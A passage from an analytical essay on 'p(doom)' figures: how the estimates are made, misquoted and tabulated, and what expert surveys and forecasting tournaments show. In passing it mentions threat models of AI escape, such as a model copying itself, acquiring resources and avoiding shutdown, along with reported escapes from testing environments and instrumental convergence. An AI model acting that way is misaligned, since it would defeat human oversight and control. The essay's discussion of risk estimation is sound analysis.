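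Experts can also divide the danger by type. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. If business continued as usual, they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, only five remained above 10%, including the concentration of power and the risk from cyberattacks and weapons. These estimates are much more useful to a minister than a p(doom) because they show where safeguards might help, but they are easy to misuse. Eighteen independent 10% risks would leave only a 15% chance of escaping all of them, so a careless reader might announce an 85% chance of catastrophe. That calculation is wrong because the risks overlap heavily, and it also combines outcomes as different as a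 million deaths and a financial loss.

Even specialists in forecasting can lose the details when they repeat someone else's number. In its announcement of AIRO, the institute says that Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he had said that things might go "really, really badly" and gave no deadline. The institute also calls two of AIRO's many figures, the 0.47% and the 6%, its "headline forecast".

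### Stories instead of forecasts

Harford points out that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. He borrows an example from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios*, in which planners at a large mainframe maker had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. They had not thought seriously about what form the computers would take. Harford thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer, because even a perfectly accurate forecast might have left the company unprepared for laptops and games consoles.

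A p(doom) has the same weakness. Someone who knows the risk is exactly 10% still doesn't know whether to prepare for an engineered plague, a coup by people using AI, or a slow loss of control that nobody notices in time. A set of scenarios would at least suggest what to watch for and which defences would be useful in more than one of them.

But the mainframe planners could also have asked for a better number, such as a forecast of the share of computing that would be done on small machines. That might have saved them, and it would have been easier to check than a story. Scenarios also don't show how much to spend on each one, whereas Jones could at least try to work that out from a 1% risk. And they can mislead in a way that bare numbers don't, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true.

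A story also takes far longer to repeat than a percentage, and people may repeat a number from it anyway. *AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario about AI, was published in 2025 and describes a race to superintelligence in detail. Some of its authors expected the events to come later than 2027, but people remembered the year in the title.

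## What sociologists of quantification see in the number

Readers who remembered the year in *AI 2027* and forgot the story are a typical case for sociologists of quantification, who study how people make and use numbers. They care less about whether a figure is right than about what people do with it. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, in *A Sociology of Quantification* (2008), start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that saying something can be an act. A couple who say "I do" at their wedding are making a marriage rather than describing one. Espeland and Stevens think that numbers, too, can be acts as well as descriptions. Hubinger's ">10%" described a belief. By posting it, he also backed a colleague who had just resigned, embarrassed his employer and gave editors a headline, and he would have done all this even if the figure had been worthless.

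### Marking and commensurating

Espeland and Stevens distinguish numbers that mark from numbers that commensurate. The number on a footballer's shirt only marks: it identifies the player, and there is no point in averaging it with the rest of the team's. Commensuration means measuring different things with a common metric, as prices do for houses and haircuts, so that differences between them become differences of amount.

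Two people's p(doom) figures can be compared only if both mean the same event by the same deadline, and they usually don't. When they don't, the figure is closer to a label, even though it looks like a commensurating number because 20% is twice 10%. It shows roughly which side of the debate someone is on, and averaging it with other people's figures makes little sense.

The two sociologists suggest looking at five aspects of any quantification: the work it takes, the reactions it provokes (reactivity), the way it disciplines people, its authority and its aesthetics. P(doom) is unusual because it takes almost no work. To count the unemployed, a statistical office has to decide whether someone who works four hours a week qualifies, train interviewers and check their returns. People can give a p(doom) on the spot, without following a fixed procedure. Carlsmith's estimate, which is built from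 six premises, is an exception. *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood* points out that better methods exist, including structured ways of questioning experts that conservation biologists have refined, but that researchers have applied them "in a piecemeal fashion". The work that normally precedes a number is therefore left to whoever compiles many people's answers into one list and has to decide what each of them meant.

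The best-known case of reactivity is the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, which Espeland studied with Michael Sauder. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021) discuss the deans they interviewed, who knew that a school's rank was a poor guide to its quality but had to chase it because applicants used it to choose. Some staff knew colleagues who had lost their jobs over low numbers. Sauder recalls the deans' frustration at seeing everything their schools did "reduced to a single number".

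Amodei sounded rather like one of these deans in September 2025. Asked on stage for his p(doom), he replied "I really hate that term" and then gave a number, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). But he was under much less pressure than a dean, who loses students by ignoring the ranking, because an executive loses very little by declining to name a percentage.

P(doom) also differs from a ranking in how the thing measured reacts. A law school can spend money on whatever the ranking counts, whereas future AI systems won't try to improve their p(doom). The people who build and regulate them might react to the estimate, though, in ways that raise or lower the risk. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who hold it stop trying to prevent it. An estimate of 10% could equally frighten governments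 into action that brings the risk below 10%. If the world survives, nobody will be able to tell whether the estimate was wrong or the warning reduced the risk.

Espeland says in the interview that her work on reactivity underplayed how numbers help to create the thing they measure. Before 2023 a researcher might have had views on deception by AI models, on chips and on governments. Interviewers have since given that researcher a p(doom), as if it were a personal attribute like height. A commentator in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* takes the opposite view, that the question is easy because "you probably have an implicit thing you already believe". Christiano's answers seem to fit Espeland's account better. He said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, so at least for him, the question didn't uncover a settled quantity.

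Espeland and Stevens use "discipline" to mean that people learn from numbers what others expect of them. Grey and Segerie say p(doom) has become "a serious metric" for researchers, policymakers and executives, and a guest on Shapira's show who has no figure must now explain why. Nobody enforces this expectation, so it is more like etiquette than the discipline of a school ranking or a sales target.

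The aesthetics of the figure are easier to see. "P(doom)" looks like mathematics, and "10%" is round and fits in a headline. Precision can also be decorative. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his p(doom) at 99.9%, which leaves humanity one chance in a thousand, and at 99.999999%, which leaves one in a hundred million. Scribner reports 99.99%. No evidence about AI could distinguish between these figures, so the extra nines are probably best read as emphasis.

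### Trust in a rule and trust in a person

The leading theory of why numbers carry authority fits p(doom) in a surprising way. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter asks why officials came to rely on calculation where they had once relied on judgement. He argues that calculation protects people whose judgement others distrust, and that officials were not simply copying the success of physics. French state engineers in the nineteenth century belonged to a secure elite, so they could calculate the benefits of a canal and still use their discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams against railways, electricity companies and rival agencies, and under that pressure it developed strict rules for weighing costs against benefits. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because strangers can accept a figure that follows from a rule without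 trusting, or even knowing, whoever worked it out.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply this idea to AI in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk. They found that calculated probabilities and thresholds were very widespread. By their account, one paper argues that building AI out of language-model agents could cut the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Another combines a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years with the assumption that such AI would immediately be an existential risk. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures have an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn the people who use them into "experts". They also see an implicit order to act in these figures, because once an author has written that some measure lowers the risk by a given percentage, not taking it looks negligent. Gowers's 0.1%,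 or eight million expected lives, had this effect on him.

These are suggestions about psychology, and the review doesn't test them. For p(doom) they seem about half right. Porter argues that people trust numbers when a rule limits the discretion of the person calculating. Anyone can rerun a simulation of asteroid orbits, but Hubinger had no rule behind his figure, which he introduced with "I personally think". Shendruk complains that readers have to "trust the source, not the method", and the Corps of Engineers used numbers to get out of that same situation. On Porter's theory, then, people who distrust AI companies ought to distrust the figure as well, and many of them did. Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". In the subtitle of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write of speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification",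 but a number doesn't disguise speculation if the public can still recognize it.

The origins of p(doom) don't fit the theory either. The officials Porter describes used numbers to satisfy hostile strangers, whereas the rationalists on LessWrong shared their estimates among friends, who knew how rough they were. Problems began when the estimates reached strangers, some of whom assumed that a rule had produced them.

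Gold has those strangers in mind when objecting that a percentage from a laboratory implies expertise and evidence. Gold points out that epidemiologists during the Covid pandemic had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and mechanisms that others had tested. Hubinger graduated in 2019, and neither he nor Coxon has ten years' professional experience. Gold's point about evidence is strong, but the one about experience is weaker. Hinton has been in the field for about half a century and gives much the same figure, and on Gold's own argument no amount of experience would qualify anyone to estimate the chance of something that nobody has observed. Gold would like laboratory staff to keep warning the public, but without the number. That would remove the false precision, though the warning would still get much of its force from the speaker's job title.

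### Thirty-nine people in one column

By November 2026, the table of estimates in Wikipedia's article on p(doom) listed 39 people in alphabetical order. It is probably the closest thing p(doom) has to an official statistic. The volunteer editors who compiled it did the work that the speakers had skipped, and the table shows how hard that work is. The six rows below are a fair sample of its problems.

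| Person | Figure and date in the table | What the person said |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | >10%, September 2026 | AI could kill all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25%, September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90%, August 2022 | Anyone below 10% or above 90% on an AI takeover is overconfident |
| Shane Legg | c. 5–50%, May 2025 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI (said in 2011) |
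| Yann LeCun | <0.01%, April 2024 | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |
| Demis Hassabis | >0%, February 2024 | "Worth researching really carefully" |

The column mixes estimates of extinction, takeover and an outcome that Amodei never defined. The 50% from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. The 5 to 50% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson covers all kinds of ways in which humans might doom themselves with AI playing a causal role. The editors explain most of this in footnotes, but a reader who only scans the column will see just larger and smaller numbers.

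The table's row for Amodei pairs his 2023 range with the date of his 2025 estimate. In July 2023 he put the risk that AI "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", as Fortune (2023) reported, and that December Roose gave Amodei's range as 10 to 25%. In September 2025 Amodei said 25%, with no range. Readers therefore can't tell from the table whether Amodei has grown more worried, which would be newsworthy because he heads an AI company.

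The table's entry for Karnofsky, a former head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, comes from his essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), which supposes that very powerful AI arrives soon, in a world much like the present one. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone "highly confident" that a takeover would or wouldn't happen in that scenario, by which he meant odds under 10% or over 90%. He was setting limits on how sure other people should be, and gave no estimate of his own in that remark. The table lists those limits as his personal p(doom), and anyone who took the midpoint would credit him with 50%.

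The error in Legg's row is simpler. The date, 23 May 2025, is when an editor looked up the interview. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* confirms that he gave it in 2011, a year after the founding of DeepMind, now one of the world's leading AI laboratories. A reader of the table would think that Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, said this after seeing ChatGPT, when he said it before most of the progress that has made people afraid. The row also omits that the question was about the consequences of "badly done AI". Someone who expected half of all AI projects to go well would have to halve the answer to get an overall risk. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 0% seems to carry a look-up date too, and Ord's 10%, which he published in 2020, is listed under the date of a news story about it, October 2023.

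LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said doom was "less likely than an asteroid", and someone converted this into the table's figure of below 0.01%. The conversion isn't obvious. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million over a century, so LeCun's comparison ought to mean below 0.0001%, a hundred times lower than the table's limit. Scribner quotes him as also saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which would allow a higher figure. LeCun also said that any guess is a wild one.

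The same "<0.01%" appears on a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner took it from there for one of the scenarios in their economics paper. They chose 50% for the arrival of AI that can do all valuable work, then 1% each for a takeover, for misaligned goals and for later failure. Since either of the last two is enough for doom, the total is 0.5 × 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about the required 0.01%. They call the scenarios illustrative and note that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for the separate probabilities. Wikipedia's article now cites their paper. Espeland and Stevens argue that numbers gain authority partly as people build other things on them, and this figure, which began as a remark about asteroids, has gained some authority in this way.

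The table gives ">0%" for Hassabis and for Altman, who had called the risk "big enough to take seriously". Sherman Kent wanted odds because phrases like "a serious possibility" were too vague, but ">0%" is vaguer than Altman's phrase. It also fits more than thirty other people in the table, most of whom don't agree with Hassabis or Altman about much.

Even the footnotes contain errors, such as the one that lists Christiano's estimate of "human extinction" as about 20%. That figure was his estimate of the chance that most humans would die, which could happen without extinction. If 60% of people died, more than three billion would still be alive.

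The editors are only partly to blame for this, because no single column could have captured what these 39 people meant. *U.S. News* similarly applied one formula to law schools with quite different missions, such as training public-service lawyers. The editors could easily correct the dates and remove Karnofsky's row, but the table would still mix different events, because many of the speakers never said which event they had in mind. Sauder advises deans to teach people that a difference of one place in a ranking means nothing, while a difference of ten may mean something. The equivalent for this table would be to ignore the gap between 10% and 25% and pay attention to the gap between LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's.

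### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

Numbers also change between one publication and the next. Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance of all humans dying within ten years. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) includes the percentage in its headline and summary but no deadline. The summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* keeps the deadline, drops the percentage and attributes the belief to "his company". Scribner wrote of a "non-zero chance" in the next decade, which could mean any probability above zero. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, told subscribers that the people racing to build superintelligence had "already calculated the odds", though Hubinger had not claimed to calculate anything.

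Shendruk's change of the deadline to "by 2030" is the most instructive, because the essay is an attack on false precision and correctly quotes "within the next decade" a few paragraphs earlier. Shendruk may have mixed in Coxon's talk of the end of the decade. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% total would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, and Hubinger, who was mainly worried about later models, might well put it lower.

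Older figures have changed too. Amodei did not define the bad outcome he had in mind, but TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it a "society-ending disaster". In the autumn of 2026, Elon Musk's p(doom) was 10 to 20% on Wikipedia, 10 to 30% in Shendruk's table and around 20% in Scribner's article.

In most of these cases, people repeated the number correctly but changed the event, the deadline or the speaker. The figures Porter describes keep their meaning in new settings because a fixed rule defines them. A newspaper that misreported a country's unemployment rate could look up the definition, but an editor who wants to know what a p(doom) means has to find the original interview, and the speaker may not have defined it there.

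### The charge of marketing

Critics now suspect people of exaggerating doom for money, where Tim Tyler in 2009 suspected they did it for attention. CBS News reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of overhyping AI's risks to boost Anthropic's reputation and business. Shendruk calls it "a safe bet" that someone benefits when insiders talk about extinction, since the talk draws attention away from the harm AI does today and from who profits by it. Bareis and colleagues argue more broadly that companies raise their own value by promoting the idea of all-powerful AI, and that a firm is sure to get attention when it warns of losing control over what it is building.

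Amodei answers that his concerns are genuine. A better reply is that many of these people said the same when they had less to gain. In the 2011 interview, years before Google bought DeepMind, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century and wanted much more money spent on reducing it. Amodei's estimate was public by July 2023. In September 2026, the warnings seemed to go against the speakers' interests. Coxon gave up stock options in a company about to go public, according to Winnerman, and The Information said Hubinger's post might complicate the share sale.

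This rules out the idea that someone invented the fear to sell shares in 2026, but the fear may still have been useful. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, which appeals more to customers who think AI is dangerous. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence of Coxon's own sincerity, but not of the sincerity of Hubinger, who gave the percentage and kept his job.

Wikipedia's table, though flawed, allows a rough test of whether a high p(doom) is good advertising. If it were, the highest figures should come from people with AI to sell. Seven people in the table are above 80%, and none of them runs a leading laboratory. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Amodei, who do or did, range from ">0%" to 25%. A cynic could answer that 10 to 25% is ideal for a seller, because it is high enough to make the product sound momentous and low enough to justify building it. Growiec and Prettner observe that industry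 leaders with estimates in this range "stay firmly on the path of unabated AI development". The suspicion that these estimates are marketing can fit high figures, middling ones and refusals to give one, so the figures alone are not enough to confirm or refute it. A seller could also sincerely believe an estimate that helps sales, though neither the sincerity nor the benefit would make the estimate correct.

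### A badge

Roose suggested that having a p(doom) matters more than its exact value. If so, the number is a sign of membership. Narayanan and Kapoor read high figures in the safety community this way, and a very low figure is presumably a sign of membership among that community's opponents.

Growiec and Prettner summarise a 2025 survey by Severin Field that gives some evidence for camps. It found that experts cluster around two views of AI. Those who see it as a tool that people can control give low estimates, and those who see it as an agent that people can't control give high ones. Part of the disagreement also depended on how familiar the experts were with the main ideas of AI safety. But we would expect the same pattern if experts were reporting their beliefs honestly, because people who believe different things about AI should give different probabilities. People with similar beliefs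 may also choose to associate with each other. The commentator on LessWrong who defends the question as easy to answer warns against using it for "leaning into tribal camps", or to work out which ideas are acceptable. The same commentator thinks an approximate consensus has a legitimate use for people who won't study the arguments themselves and can reasonably defer to those who have.

A person's p(doom) is an imperfect sign of which camp they belong to. Amodei condemns "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way", and complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. Yet his own estimate is 25%, higher than the 20% given by Bengio, who is far more critical of the companies.

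People also revise their numbers, which they would have little reason to do if the numbers only signalled membership of a group. Carlsmith went from 5% to more than 10% in about a year. Dan Hendrycks went from about 20% to more than 80% in two years, according to a footnote in Wikipedia's table. But both moved towards the view that earns respect among their colleagues, so they may have been influenced by those colleagues as well as by arguments.

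### What the scale leaves out

Sociologists of quantification don't usually want to abolish numbers. *The Quantification Trap* (Recht, 2026) summarises their classic works as describing a series of trade-offs, in which people gain a common language and clear questions but lose nuance, experts lose discretion, and individuals disappear into averages.

P(doom) involved that sort of trade-off. It let a trade regulator, a live-streamer and a Nobel laureate answer the same question in a form that people could remember and repeat. They understood the question differently, but that can be an advantage at first. Sociologists call something a boundary object when different groups use it in different ways and can still work together through it, as climate negotiators did with the 2°C target. Carlsmith says he gave numbers mostly to help "productive disagreement", which requires a common subject.

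When people reduced AI risk to a single number, the first thing they left out was how the harm would happen. Bareis and colleagues found a similar gap in the academic literature, where almost no paper discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which any dangerous AI would depend. Their review covers only journal articles indexed by September 2024, and much work on those subjects has appeared elsewhere. Their criticism still applies fully to p(doom), because nobody can tell from a percentage alone where to start looking for a bottleneck.

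The scale also leaves out harm that falls on some people and not on others, because extinction would fall on everyone. Shendruk lists an 86-year-old woman who lost nearly $1 million to swindlers using deepfakes of Canada's prime minister, and a child struck by a self-driving car. A public database of such incidents has more than 1,600 entries, none of which need change anyone's p(doom). The scale excludes these harms because it measures a single event, not because it uses numbers. The 2023 statement on extinction contained no percentage and didn't mention present victims either, while the study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks included percentages for the concentration of power.

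Finally, a probability does not show who accepted the risk. Amodei told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and Coxon objected to the same thing. Porter describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", and arguing over whether the chance is 1% or 10% can likewise put off the question of who may take that chance on everyone else's behalf. Growiec and Prettner's model gives the decision to a benevolent planner, but in practice the companies have kept building while other people discuss the number.

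## Whether the estimates carry information about the risk

Sociologists can study p(doom) without asking whether anyone's figure is any good, but its defenders and critics have to ask, and this is the first point on which they disagree. Price and Jones treat expert estimates as weak evidence about AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat them mostly as evidence about the experts. Surveys and forecasting tournaments test these views better than interviews do, because the organisers fix the wording and ask many people the same question. If the answers carry information about AI, small changes in the question shouldn't change them much, and people who have forecast AI well so far should lean in the same direction on the larger risk.

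### Four questions for AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated its 2022 survey on a larger scale. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of six leading venues for AI research (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). About 15%, or 2,778 people, replied. Nearly all answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI, and each also received one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

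| Question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment? | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Will human inability to control future advanced AI cause the same outcome? | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will the long-run effect be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

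The medians look similar, but the means are less consistent. The mean in the second row is higher than the mean in the first, which is as illogical as it was in 2022. The gap might have been noise then, but the 2023 samples are larger, and chance alone would produce a 3.2-point gap between their means less than one time in a hundred. Respondents seem to find extinction more likely when the question names a cause.

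Respondents to the general question had to assume that the powerful machines exist, and they could count outcomes other than extinction as "extremely bad". Both differences should push the answers up, but the mean is the lowest of the four. The most likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they had to leave room for the four better outcomes. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for this question fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the first question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, so the apparent trend depends on which question is reported.

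Adding a 100-year deadline made no clear difference to the estimates. That would make sense if researchers expected any catastrophe to come this century, but their forecasts of timing also depended on the wording. In aggregate, they gave even odds that machines could beat people at every task by 2047 and that machines could do every occupation by 2116, even though occupations consist largely of tasks.

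A common complaint about the survey is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this well. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The median was still 5% among people who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so activists can't have produced the result. But this also makes the result weaker evidence about AI. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", and someone who has never considered the question and answers 5% may only mean "unlikely, but not absurd".

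The 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* were asked the first question in the table. Their median answer was 10%, compared with the researchers' 5%. It matches the researchers' better-known median of 10%, but that figure is for the second question.

AI Impacts argues that rough guesses are still worth having, because people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction. Its survey refutes that assumption, but this is a fact about researchers rather than about the risk. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI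 Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show how far opinion has moved.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Ten invented answers reproduce the pattern in the first row of the table: 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is 160 ÷ 10, or 16%, and the two highest answers account for 115 of those 160 points. Because nobody can answer less than zero, one pessimist can raise the mean far more than one optimist can lower it.

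The mean and the median also respond to different people's answers. If the person at 75% moves to 95%, the mean rises to 18% and the median does not change. If the two people at 5% move to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises only to 17%. Something similar happened in the real survey, where the share of researchers who answered 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51% across the three extinction questions. If one researcher in ten moves from below 10% to 10% or more, the headline figure can go from 5% to 10%.

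An editor could accurately report that these ten people put the risk at 16% on average, that their median estimate is 5%, or that four in ten put it at 10% or higher. Grace and colleagues used the last kind of statement in their abstract. The median is the best guide to what an ordinary respondent thinks, but it doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. A government that thought each respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, just as a forecaster torn between several probabilities should average them.

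Confusion about small probabilities can also raise the mean. Suppose everyone believes the risk is 1%, but people have so little feel for small probabilities that a third of them write 0.1% and another third write 10%. The median is still 1%, while the mean is 3.7%. Growiec and Prettner cite a mean from Metaculus, where users in March 2026 gave a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct, or nearly so, by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The typical user probably gives a lower estimate.

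### Two per cent or one in thirty million

People seem to have little feel for small probabilities. In a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the same college graduates estimated the risk of extinction twice. Their median for extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, and their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, reports that when Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list of examples, several respondents simply chose whichever number was now the lowest. They may have meant only that extinction by AI was as unlikely as anything on the list. Taken literally, 1 in 30 million would put the risk from AI at a thirtieth of the asteroid risk in Ord's table. It is hard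 to believe that people who had just said 2% meant that, and neither answer looks like a good measurement of what they believed.

Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. There are no death records for extinction, so the experiment can't show which of the public's answers was better.

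At the time of the interview, the institute had not run the same test on experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect on people who already had considered views or who worked with probabilities every day. A critic replied that an effect of nearly six orders of magnitude could be much smaller and still matter. The institute had also added the examples and switched from percentages to odds at the same time, and the commenters disagreed about which change had the larger effect.

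### Experts against superforecasters

That announcement presents the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people whose past forecasts had proved unusually accurate. They forecast, explained their reasons, read each other's arguments and forecast again, with money for those who persuaded others. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. (In the interview, Karger mistakenly quoted these two as the figures for AI.)

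The individual forecasts behind the medians vary enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of those forecasts, puts the 5th percentile for extinction by AI at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%, roughly 400,000 times as high, even after excluding the seven people who answered zero. Everyone was forecasting the same event by the same deadline, so different definitions of "doom" can't explain the spread.

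The two groups were also not representative of their professions. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. A commenter suggested that specialists willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world may be unusually open to strange ideas.

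Four months of discussion barely changed either side's estimates. On one question the gap narrowed from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, but one group's figure was still about ten times the other's. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this is puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already think when no known answer can prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

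That second finding shows that those participants misjudged their colleagues, not that they misjudged AI. Nobody changed their mind partly for practical reasons. One participant recalled a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that came more than a week later, after the participant had forgotten the details.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and better conditions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. Participants read, wrote and talked by video over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The study defined "existential catastrophe"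 as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
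| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Both groups also think powerful AI is almost certainly coming this century (third row), so the gap doesn't come from disagreement about whether it will arrive. If the risk without such AI is negligible, the sceptics' final answer implies about a 0.13% chance of catastrophe once it exists, and the concerned group's implies about 23%. They disagree about what happens next, including how quickly AI would outstrip people at everything else, how often it would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

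This reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in many-step theoretical arguments. Rodriguez concluded from the last row that the sceptics mainly expect things to go wrong later. That may be right, but the row also covers outcomes milder than extinction, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the longer period.

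The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but if it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if it had not happened by 2030. Averaged over both possible answers, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The escapes from testing environments that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 resemble part of this event, though an escape alone would not be enough for the answer to be yes.

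This result is disappointing for Hickman's advice to argue about warning signs. The institute points out that there is probably no question that would settle the matter, because people who expected its answer to change their minds would already disagree less. Events may change more minds than arguments do. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

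### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, proposes that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. The survey asked 111 people how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain terms, but it didn't ask for a p(doom). Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

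Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of it may come from how Field recruited people. About 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey replied, most of those on the list had papers at one machine-learning conference, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. People who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so their concern may have come before their knowledge.

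Field also had participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear change in their views. Less than five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the eleven sceptics in the institute's collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the case for concern, and their estimate of the risk moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. Ignorance may therefore explain why some researchers dismiss the risk, but it can't explain why these sceptics did.

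### The record so far

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
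| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

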